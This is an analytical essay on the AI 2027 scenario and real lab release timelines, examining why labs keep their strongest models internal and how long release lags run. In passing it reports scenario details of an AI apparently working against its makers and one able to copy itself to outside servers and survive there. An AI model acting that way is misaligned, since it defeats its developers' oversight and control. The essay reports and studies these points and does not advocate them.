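# The gap between internal and public AI capabilities in the AI 2027 scenario

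## What gap does AI 2027 assume?

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, starting in mid-2025. In the darker of its two endings, OpenBrain has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task by December 2027. OpenBrain sells its best models to any paying customer through 2025 and 2026, but stops in January 2027. For most of 2027, it uses its newest models only internally, mainly for AI research, while the public, America's allies and most of the US government have an increasingly outdated picture of what AI can do.

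Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and worked on it full time with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland explained that the team tried to pick the most likely course on the large questions, such as timing and the government's involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. So it would be unfair to judge the scenario by an exact month or headcount rather than by the order of events and the rough size of the intervals.

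OpenBrain stands for whichever company leads. AI 2027 places its rivals 3 to 9 months behind it, and puts DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, about six months behind in mid-2026. These lags matter for the gap between internal and public capabilities because someone who cannot use OpenBrain's newest model can still use a competitor's.

### Three meanings of "gap"

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders also have access. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it similarly in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research. They expect companies to deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Limited external release gives access to selected partners, customers or testers, but not the general public. Public release means any ordinary customer can use the model,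 free or for a fee.

"Gap" can refer to three things. Release lag is the time between a model's first internal deployment and its public release. The capability gap is how much better the best internal model is than the best publicly available model at a given time. The knowledge gap is the difference between what insiders know about current AI capabilities and what outsiders know or believe.

In May 2027, the scenario includes a release lag, a capability gap and a knowledge gap. OpenBrain has been using Agent-2 for four months and has no near-term plans to release it, so the release lag is already four months and still growing. The capability gap is wider than the one between Agent-2 and the public models, because OpenBrain's researchers now use Agent-3, which writes code better and faster than the best human engineer, while the best products OpenBrain sells to the public are still Agent-1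 and a cheaper variant of it. There is a knowledge gap because the President has seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing, while most academics, politicians, civil servants and journalists underestimate how fast AI is advancing.

These quantities can change independently. If models improve slowly, a company can withhold one for six months and still be only slightly ahead of what it sells. A company could publish detailed test results for a model it refuses to sell, which would close much of the knowledge gap but leave the capability gap open. Outsiders can also misjudge a model that is already on sale. The AI Futures Project gives two causes for the public's ignorance in May 2027: very few people have access to OpenBrain's newest capabilities, and the truth sounds like science fiction. Releasing models promptly would remove only the first cause.

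Release lag is also hard to measure precisely. By late 2025 in the story, "finishes training" has become a loose expression because OpenBrain keeps updating its models after they enter service. Agent-2 receives new weights (the numbers that make up the model and that training adjusts) every day. A product that reaches customers may therefore differ a good deal from the system of the same name that OpenBrain's researchers used six months earlier.

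### OpenBrain's models and who knew of them

AI 2027 names a series of OpenBrain models and dates most of them. Its two endings share the same history up to October 2027. Agent-5 appears in the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain continues development. Safer-4 appears in the "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and rebuilds from an older base.

| Model | Internal use | Public release | Who knew before release, or without one |
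|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Not stated | On sale by late 2025 | Not stated |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | OpenBrain; the US government, which receives assurances about its safety |
| Agent-1-mini | Not stated | Late 2026 | Not stated |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | None | About 200 staff and 50 US officials; Chinese spies, who steal the weights in February |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | None in its full form | The President and his advisers by May; China, through a spy; close allies in August |
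| Agent-3-mini | Not stated | July 2027 | Outside evaluators, one week ahead |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | None | Insiders; China knows of the plans by August; the public learns from a leak in October |
| Agent-5 (race) | November 2027 | By mid-2028 | A joint company and government committee; senior officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress from December |
| Safer-4 (slowdown) | April 2028 | A smaller version in May 2028 | OpenBrain and the joint committee |

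In AI 2027, competition limits the gap between OpenBrain's internal models and those available to the public. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 within a few months, in early 2026, after several competing public models, one of them free to download, match or exceed Agent-0. It releases Agent-1-mini in late 2026, when competitors again seem to be catching up. In July 2027, trailing American companies release systems that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, so the public can buy something close to what OpenBrain had six months earlier. OpenBrain then responds with a partial release, Agent-3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model trained to imitate Agent-3.

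AI 2027 describes almost no limited release in the first half of 2027. No trusted customers or outside testers get access to Agent-2, and officials learn about it through presentations. Outside evaluators first appear in July, when they test the smaller Agent-3-mini.

Several marginal notes and footnotes in the PDF edition of the scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) give more detail about the gap than the main text does. One lists the members of the "silo", the small group that knows Agent-2's full capabilities. The silo includes 200 OpenBrain employees: 10 executives, 140 people who work on capabilities, 25 on security and monitoring, 15 on the company's own risk policies and 10 on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. It also includes 50 officials from the White House (15), the Departments of Defense and Energy (10 each), the federal cybersecurity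 agency CISA (10) and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models (5). OpenBrain's security in early 2026 is typical of a company with 3,000 staff. If OpenBrain is about that size, more than nine in ten of its employees are outside the silo.

Knowledge of the internal capabilities also departs from the usual lines of trust. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because it wants to stay on good terms with the one body that could stop it. Congress is left out, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it in a note as too slow, too divided and too far out of the loop to intervene. Chinese intelligence has Agent-2's weights from February onward and later learns of Agent-3's design, so China's government knows far more than Britain's.

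OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, before deployment, but it took "deployment" to mean external deployment only. This lets it keep the letter of the agreement while Agent-2 and Agent-3 transform its research without London's knowledge. The European Union is similarly behind, according to a note, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. In August the White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, limited access to some copies of Agent-3, which is by then five months old and weeks away from being succeeded by a newer model.

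In another note, Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that a delay of a few months between internal results and release is common, and that developers spend part of it on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenBrain is also still improving Agent-2 quickly through further training, so it has no particular reason to release it in January 2027. Withholding Agent-2 at that point would therefore not look unusual, even to an outsider who knew every release date. The departure from normal practice becomes clear only in the spring, when OpenBrain decides to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future and still has no plans to release Agent-2.

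The remaining footnote of this kind is in the early-2026 chapter, a year before the withholding starts. According to the footnote, safety researchers have long treated the automation of AI research as the most important dangerous capability to watch. OpenBrain instead cites that danger as a reason not to inform the public. Kokotajlo and colleagues date the "beginning of a gap" between internal and public capabilities to this point, and write that the public's understanding of the frontier becomes "increasingly delayed" because AI research is what the models do best.

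This seems slightly at odds with the main text, where OpenBrain puts Agent-1 on sale in the same chapter. The two are consistent if the early gap is mostly in what the public knows. Customers can use Agent-1, but few of them run an AI laboratory, so few see it do the work it does best. OpenBrain also keeps improving its internal copies. AI 2027 says that it omits incremental releases for brevity and that OpenBrain would probably release more often than the main text shows, so it is unclear how far the public version trails the internal one during 2026.

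OpenBrain keeps even Agent-4's existence secret until October 2027, when an employee leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times*. The public learns all at once about the model, its test results on biological weapons and persuasion, and the company's evidence that the model may be working against its makers. The political backlash is immediate. This knowledge gap lasts only about a month, but in that month OpenBrain makes roughly four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress.

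### The AI R&D progress multiplier

That last figure comes from the AI R&D progress multiplier, which AI 2027 uses to track OpenBrain's acceleration. The multiplier is how many times faster a lab improves its algorithms with AI help than it would without. If OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it, the multiplier is 1.5, or "50% faster". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading project, neither of which may significantly scale up its computing power. The first uses AI to speed up its algorithmic work, and the second may not use any AI from after 2024 for that purpose. The multiplier is N if the first version makes as much progress in one week as the second makes in N weeks.

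The multiplier covers all of algorithmic research, including the time spent waiting for experiments to run, so it stays modest even when AI does some of the work extremely fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder, a system that does the job of the best human programmer faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers, would speed up coding about a hundredfold. They estimate an overall multiplier of 5 for such a system, because experiments would still take time and people would still have to decide what to try next and what the results mean. The scenario uses a slightly more conservative multiplier of 4 when Agent-3 reaches that level.

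| Date in the story | Source of the speed-up | Multiplier | One month's algorithmic progress, at the pace of humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | 1.5 months |
| January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2x | 2 months |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | 3 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | 4 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10x | 10 months |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's AIs | 25x | About 2 years |
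| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50x | About 4 years |

Progress is fastest after coding is fully automated. From March, OpenBrain uses its surplus programming labour to build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 still lacks, above all research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

These figures apply only to algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of overall AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to greater computing power, which in the story keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of *m* therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about (*m* + 1)/2. At 10x this is 5.5, which the AI Futures Project rounds to "about 5x". The multiplier is also a relative speed and doesn't measure how much progress remains possible. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, halves every year under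 human research. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but only some five to ten times before the research ran into the same diminishing returns and physical limits that humans would have met after five to ten years.

The multiplier is hard to check against events because it compares a lab with the same lab without AI, which does not exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated its values by reasoning about the steps of research and by surveying AI researchers, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast rests substantially on intuitive judgement. In the same month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original calculations and put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. A significant part of the change came from lower expectations of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.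 The scenario's multipliers of 1.5x, 2x and 3x fall in that period, so the project's own later work counts against the first rows of the table.

The multiplier belongs to the best internal model, and it is what turns a constant delay in months into a widening difference in ability.

### Which years the assumption covers

Everything unusual about OpenBrain's release policy happens in 2027, which AI 2027 also treats as the less certain part of its forecast. Its predictions through the end of 2026 rely heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From January 2027, feedback from AI-assisted research dominates, and AI 2027 says the year's advances could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

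The 2027 date was never firm. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion, the self-reinforcing loop in which AI improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept the original date because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Readers can therefore tie the assumed gap to a date or to a level of capability. In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January 2027, when the model triples the pace of algorithmic progress and might be able to copy itself to outside servers and survive there. A real model could reach that level well before or well after that date.

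The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement, dates the superhuman coder from when the leading company develops one internally. In the scenario, this happens in March 2027, but the public gets access only in July, and only to a reduced version, Agent-3-mini. To someone who judged the forecast by products on sale, the milestone would seem to arrive at least four months late even if the forecast were exactly right.

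Evidence from 2024 to 2026 can test the early form of the assumption, including whether the usual delay before public release is a few months, whether internal models were already pulling ahead at AI research in particular, whether agreements with government testers cover only external release, and whether officials hear of new models before the public does. It cannot settle what a lab would do with a model like Agent-2. If a company releases its best model within a few months in 2026, that fits the scenario, where OpenBrain does the same that year, but it also fits a world where companies never withhold models. A lab that kept its best model from the public during 2026 would be more informative, because it would be withholding models earlier than OpenBrain does in the scenario.

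## Why would a lab hold back its best model?

In April 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the general public. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain starts withholding models in January 2027. Whether Anthropic's decision is an early case of this depends on its reasons. A lab can have half a dozen motives for keeping a model in-house, and most would stop applying within months.

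### What a lab gains

OpenBrain cites the "dangers" of Agent-2 as its reason for withholding the model, but Kokotajlo and colleagues put the word in quotation marks and add that the company really wants to focus on its own AI research. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, explains why that could be rational. Once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, selling it also equips the company's competitors.

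A lab can use a model for research and sell it at the same time, so this research advantage is easy to overstate. OpenBrain would get its threefold speed-up from Agent-2 even if customers had the model. Withholding helps only by denying the model to rivals and leaving more chips for research. The scenario's multipliers allow a rough estimate of how much the denial slows a rival. A rival using the Agent-1 of early 2026 makes 1.5 months of algorithmic progress, measured at the human pace, in a month. With Agent-2 it would make three. Six months of withholding would deprive that rival of nine months of progress, assuming Agent-2 helped it as much as it helps OpenBrain. Withholding Agent-1 a year earlier would have deprived it of at most half a month of progress per month, and probably less, since rivals had decent models of their own.

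A lab might hold back its best model because serving customers uses chips that it could use for research. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander predicts that AI companies will release few new models in the middle of an intelligence explosion because "they'd rather spend those resources exploding faster". He presents his takeaways as his own opinions, which the rest of the AI 2027 team may not share. In the scenario itself, OpenBrain does release a new model, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027, while its research is accelerating sharply. According to a note, OpenBrain designed this smaller model to need little compute so that serving it would not slow internal work. A lab short of chips might therefore release a smaller model instead of withholding new models altogether.

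A model can also cost too much to run. Even a lab with spare chips might find few customers willing to pay for a very large model. Labs can usually fix this by making the model more efficient, so high serving costs tend to delay a release rather than prevent it. Continuing gains from training, which give OpenBrain a reason to wait in January 2027, also tend to delay a release, though a lab whose model improves every day could wait indefinitely.

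Fear of misuse can keep a model private for longer. A lab that sells a model to anyone also sells it to criminals, and filters that block dangerous requests take time to build. AI Frontiers suggests using the delay as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can buy one as good. For this to work, the lab must give those firms access before it releases the model to the public.

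Selling a model also lets rivals copy some of its ability through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model acquires much of the original's ability at far lower cost. OpenBrain makes Agent-3-mini this way. A competitor can try the same thing by buying access to a model, asking it a great many questions and training on the answers. Anthropic appears to take the threat seriously. *"Trust Us" Is Not a Control Surface*, a web essay critical of the company, quotes its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, a public model released in June 2026. The announcement describes filters that send requests to an older model if they relate to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation.

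### What a lab gives up

A lab that holds back its best model gives up sales, and in 2026 AI labs' sales are large. Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to the one unnamed source cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). A run rate scales up recent revenue to a full year, so it is neither a year's actual income nor an audited number. The figures for OpenAI are even less certain. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a run rate above $40 billion. Less than seven weeks later, in late September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cited unnamed sources for annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. The two measures may not count the same things.

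At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $5.4 billion a month. Customers would keep paying for older models, so withholding a new one wouldn't forfeit all of that revenue. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, each month of delay would cost roughly $540 million. The true percentage is unknown and would depend heavily on what rivals were selling.

Google's early chatbots show how quickly a rival's launch can change a lab's decision to hold back a model. Louis Bouchard, who writes about AI, says Google had strong conversational models such as Meena and LaMDA before 2022 but kept them largely internal. He attributes this to worries about accuracy and safety, and to the risk to a search business worth $175 billion a year. His explanation is an outsider's guess at Google's motives, but the sequence of events is clear enough. OpenAI released ChatGPT and found that people would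 pay for it. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, five days after OpenAI began charging. In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 under the same kind of pressure.

Investor pressure before a share listing may affect when a lab releases its best model, but it gives the lab little reason to hold the model back for long. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to list their shares later in the year, and expected each to time the release of its strongest model to suit the listing. That could delay a launch by some weeks as easily as bring it forward.

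Holding back its best model could also make it harder for a lab to recruit researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that departures from Google DeepMind had raised doubts about its prospects, while its top public models often ranked outside the top five on leaderboards. The article suggested that one researcher had left because Anthropic offered a better scientific opportunity, and not mainly for money. A lab with a superior secret model might offer the best opportunity, but job candidates would have trouble telling it apart from a lab that was falling behind.

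A lab that releases nothing also learns less about how its models behave when the public uses them. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before relying on them for models as capable as Mythos Preview. The plan shows that public use is valuable, but also that a lab can learn some of the same things by releasing a weaker model.

### Does the need for sales force a release?

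SE Gyges, a critic of AI 2027, argued in August 2025 that whether a lab would hold back its best model depends on how it makes money. Google has plenty of cash from other businesses, so it could use a vastly improved model internally and would be much less likely to sell it directly. OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024 by Gyges's estimate, and competitors offered similar services at similar prices, so it had little room to raise prices without a much better product. On this view, a lab like OpenBrain could not afford to keep its best model secret.

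A commenter, S.K., took this to mean that OpenBrain would sell its most powerful models directly, and called the point a crux. He argued that selling the full models instead of "mini" versions would disrupt the economy sooner and attract more government attention. Gyges conceded that the objection might not require the lab to sell its most powerful model, but doubted that a reduced version would solve the safety problem. A small model trained on a large one has some of the large one's abilities, and a determined buyer could extract them with enough queries.

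The reply explains why a lab might prefer to sell a reduced model, but not whether it could afford to. That depends on whether the reduced model still beats what rivals sell, as Agent-3-mini does. OpenBrain's policy is harder to defend in the first half of 2027, before Agent-3-mini's release. A rival three months behind, the shortest lag AI 2027 allows, could sell something like the January version of Agent-2 in April, and OpenBrain would then lose customers to a model it had already surpassed. In the story, rivals' comparable models arrive only in July. Holding back for six months is commercially plausible only if no competitor is both close enough to offer a better model than OpenBrain's public one and willing to sell it.

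### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave misuse as its reason for holding back Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could turn many of them into working attacks with no human guidance. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class at scale, but first needed better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Meanwhile, 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

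Outsiders could check part of this because Anthropic named a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, both since patched. The software developer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (2026), contrasted the case with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 out of general caution, and considered the danger from Mythos Preview much more concrete. Among the sceptics, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that Anthropic had not reported how often the model raised false alarms or compared it with the standard tools for finding flaws in code. Without that information, it is hard to judge how much the model would add to what attackers already have.

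Anthropic's own rules did not require it to hold the model back. The model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies it, says the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, an online discussion, one reader took this as a failure of the policy, while another thought it only meant that the policy does not address this specific danger. Since the decision was voluntary, other considerations could have influenced it.

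Serving cost was probably one reason. In late March a misconfigured website exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents, including drafts of a launch post. According to The Decoder, the drafts called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". They also described a slow rollout, for security reasons, starting with a small group of customers. Anthropic described them as early drafts. In its April announcement, Anthropic no longer cited cost and gave only the missing safeguards as an obstacle to wider release.

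Later prices fit the drafts. Once their free credits ran out, partners paid $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of input and $125 per million of output for Mythos Preview. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal web page, lists the public Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. These prices are only indirect evidence of cost, since Anthropic may have accepted a thinner margin to win customers.

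R&D World, a trade publication, argued in April that scarce computing capacity "likely also shaped the decision". OpenAI had just closed its video generator Sora, saying it needed the chips for coding and business customers and for an unreleased model. Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software such as OpenClaw, and Claude's website had been available only 98.73% of the time over 90 days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave better evidence of the strain. Clubic (2026) reported in *"It surprised us"* that he said revenue and usage had grown about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter, when the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth in a year.

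This evidence shows that Anthropic was short of chips, but not that the shortage was the deciding reason for holding back the model. Anthropic could have released the model publicly and limited demand by charging a very high price. On the other hand, the restricted programme required little of Anthropic. The $100 million of free usage it promised partners equals little more than half a day's revenue at the rate Reuters reported for July.

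Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a less flattering motive. Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes him speaking of "fear-based marketing" and comparing Anthropic's announcement to selling bomb shelters to people one is about to bomb. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his view of its motives deserves some skepticism. But a dramatic announcement lets a company advertise a model without serving it to millions of people, which reduces the usual disadvantage of withholding it.

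The research motive matters most for AI 2027, but most of the evidence suggests it was not Anthropic's main reason for holding back Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it used the model heavily for coding and generating data, but a lab would do that with any model, whether or not it had been released. The choice of partners is stronger evidence, because a company that mainly wanted to keep a research tool from its rivals would be unlikely to begin by giving it to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, even for security work. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and a week later it released a public model with filters.

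Misuse concerns and limited computing capacity are much harder to separate as explanations. Either would lead a company to start with a few trusted customers and later release a cheaper public model, and Anthropic's public model had both stronger filters and a lower price. To tell them apart, we would need to know what Anthropic would have done in April with plenty of chips but no safeguards, or with good safeguards but too few chips.

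### When withholding would pay

A lab can compare what customers would pay for the use of a chip with the value of the research it could run on that chip instead. While a model mainly writes other people's software, selling access is usually worth more, because the revenue also buys more chips. This changes when the model can bring the next model forward by months, as Agent-2 does in AI 2027. Once the model is worth more as a researcher than as a product, serving customers slows the lab's progress and helps any rival that buys access move faster.

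Even then, a lab short of chips could raise its prices or sell a smaller model. To withhold its best model completely, it would need a long enough lead that no competitor would soon sell an equivalent. It would also need money that does not depend on new products, either from another business, as Google has, or from investors willing to fund it based on results they see only in private. And if it had a good way to sell the model without its research abilities, it would do that instead.

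That last condition may be the hardest to meet. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so it already sells a model with some abilities blocked for ordinary customers. *"Trust Us" Is Not a Control Surface* reports that Fable 5 also had a separate measure aimed at requests that look like frontier AI development. If such filters worked well, a lab could sell its best model to the public and still reserve the model's AI research abilities for itself.

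## How long did models stay inside the labs?

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public could first buy a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, 105 days later. Few release lags have such firm dates at both ends. This lag is close to those in AI 2027, where OpenBrain sells a reduced version of Agent-3 about four months after it starts using the original. GPT-4 had already taken about seven months to reach the public in 2022 and 2023, before the scenario was published, and the dates since then don't show that lags have grown.

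According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (2023), the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI had been testing and improving it since then. OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later, depending on which day in August training ended. Some people had already used the model without knowing it through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had opened to a waiting list five weeks earlier. Microsoft confirmed on launch day that the chatbot ran on GPT-4.

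### The dates since 2024

The table covers the most important models from 2024 to November 2026. A blank cell means the date is not established, not that the company refused to give it.

| Model | First known internal use | Announced | Limited external release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | | 12 September 2024 | | Preview version 12 September 2024; full version 5 December 2024 |
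| o3 (OpenAI) | | 20 December 2024 | Safety testers could apply from 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 |
| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | By July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | | |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | | 7 August 2025 | | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | | February 2026 | | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Partners from 7 April 2026 | None |
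| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Before 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Testers before 9 June; Mythos 5 for partners from 9 June | Fable 5 on 9 June; suspended 12 June, back around the end of June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | By June 2026 | | | After late June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026, as an unreleased model | Selected organisations from 3 September 2026 | September 2026 |
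| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | | 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By 28 September 2026 | None; press report on 28 September 2026 | | Planned for October 2026, then shelved |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Before 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Mythos 5.2, by application | Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 |

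Several of these models, including GPT-5 and Fable 5, went on sale the day their makers announced them, so the public dates don't show how long staff had been using them. AI Frontiers mentions "extensive internal testing" before GPT-5's launch but doesn't say how long it lasted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using the new model before its release for software migrations they could not otherwise have completed. Such migrations take time, but the announcement doesn't say when they began.

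OpenAI's two reasoning models of 2024 are more informative because the company announced them early. In September 2024, it published test results for the full version of o1 but released only a preview, and customers waited another 84 days for the full model. The wait for o3 was 117 days, or 44 days if we count deep research, a research tool that ran on a version of o3 and was available to ChatGPT's highest-paying subscribers from 2 February 2025. Later that month, Sam Altman said OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of shipping it separately, but in April he said the company would release o3 after all. If he had kept to the February plan, o3 would now count as a cancelled model, even though a version of it was already on sale.

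The delay before release is harder to measure for OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Less than three weeks later, it announced GPT-5, which it said was a different model. An experimental model like this may never be released under its own name. Its methods are more likely to reach the public inside later models, in which case the delay has no single end date.

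### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

During training, Anthropic saw early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a 24-hour review, the first of its kind, that the company held before letting staff use the model widely, to check that it would not damage internal systems. An early version went into internal use on 24 February. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave selected partners access to it.

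On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Fable 5 as the public version of a model that Anthropic had considered too disruptive to release less than three months before. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) more carefully called it a first "Mythos-tier" model, and noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share listing just over a week before the launch.

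The difference in wording matters because Fable 5 is a new model, not Mythos Preview with filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of "a new large language model". Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. Partners who had been using Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, which Anthropic expected them to find "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the older model in most cases.

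Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, so the 105 days from 24 February to 9 June measure how long Anthropic had a certain level of ability before selling it to the public. Fable 5's own release lag must have been shorter.

Anthropic's claims about its models put a rough upper limit on that lag. On 7 April it described Mythos Preview as substantially beyond any model it had trained before. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so if the April claim was true, Anthropic did not yet have a finished Mythos 5, and Fable 5's lag was at most 63 days. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, so by the same reasoning it did not yet have Fable 5.1, which came out 84 days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 calls it the company's "latest and most capable" model, and Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later.

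These limits hold only if Anthropic's statements are true. Even then, staff could have been using an unfinished successor that was not yet better than the model on sale, much as they used an early version of Mythos Preview. The September wording is also weaker than the June wording, since "latest" might refer only to models the company had announced. Still, the June statement is hard to reconcile with a policy like OpenBrain's, because in May 2027 OpenBrain could not truthfully say that its newest product had the same weights as the best model it had ever trained.

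Frequent releases alone would not show that models spent little time inside the labs. A lab could release a new model every ten weeks and still have used each one internally for six months first, if it always kept two or three finished, unreleased models in-house.

### Whose wait ended in June?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Project post from around 24 June, still counted Mythos as unreleased two weeks after Fable 5's launch. It dates the first internal deployment of Mythos to 24 February, "4 months ago", and treats Fable separately. It does not count a limited release to partners as a public one, because outsiders miss most of the benefits. Axios, looking at the same events, considered the wait for a public release over.

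The AI Futures Project has a point, because Fable 5's safeguards withhold some of what made Mythos Preview unusual. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request that triggers a filter, so Fable 5 performs only about as well as that model on cybersecurity tests, according to the June system card. But Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a filter. In those sessions, Fable 5 was effectively as good as Mythos 5, so 105 days is a fair measure of how long those users waited.

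AI research is the ability that matters most in AI 2027, and Fable 5 has a filter for part of it, including work such as building the systems that train frontier models and designing AI chips. Anthropic says the filter should not affect the vast majority of AI development. It says it worries that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose safeguards are weaker. So the release on 9 June let web developers use the model for their work, but rival labs still could not get its help with their next training run.

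The public's first period of access was also short. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, records that access stopped on 12 June, after the US government issued an export-control directive. The suspension lasted about 18 days, although Anthropic's notice that the models were available again is undated. The wait was about 126 days if counted to the return of access. The launch date is better for judging Anthropic's release policy, since the company had already decided to sell the model, while the later date is better for judging what the public could use.

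At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra cost only until 22 June, then charge for usage until it had enough computing capacity. The suspension took up most of that two-week period. The lag would be even longer if public access were counted from the day the model became a standard part of a subscription.

### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI began giving selected organisations access to the model on 3 September, 27 days later, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The release lag was longer than 27 days, because OpenAI must have been testing the model before it issued the warning.

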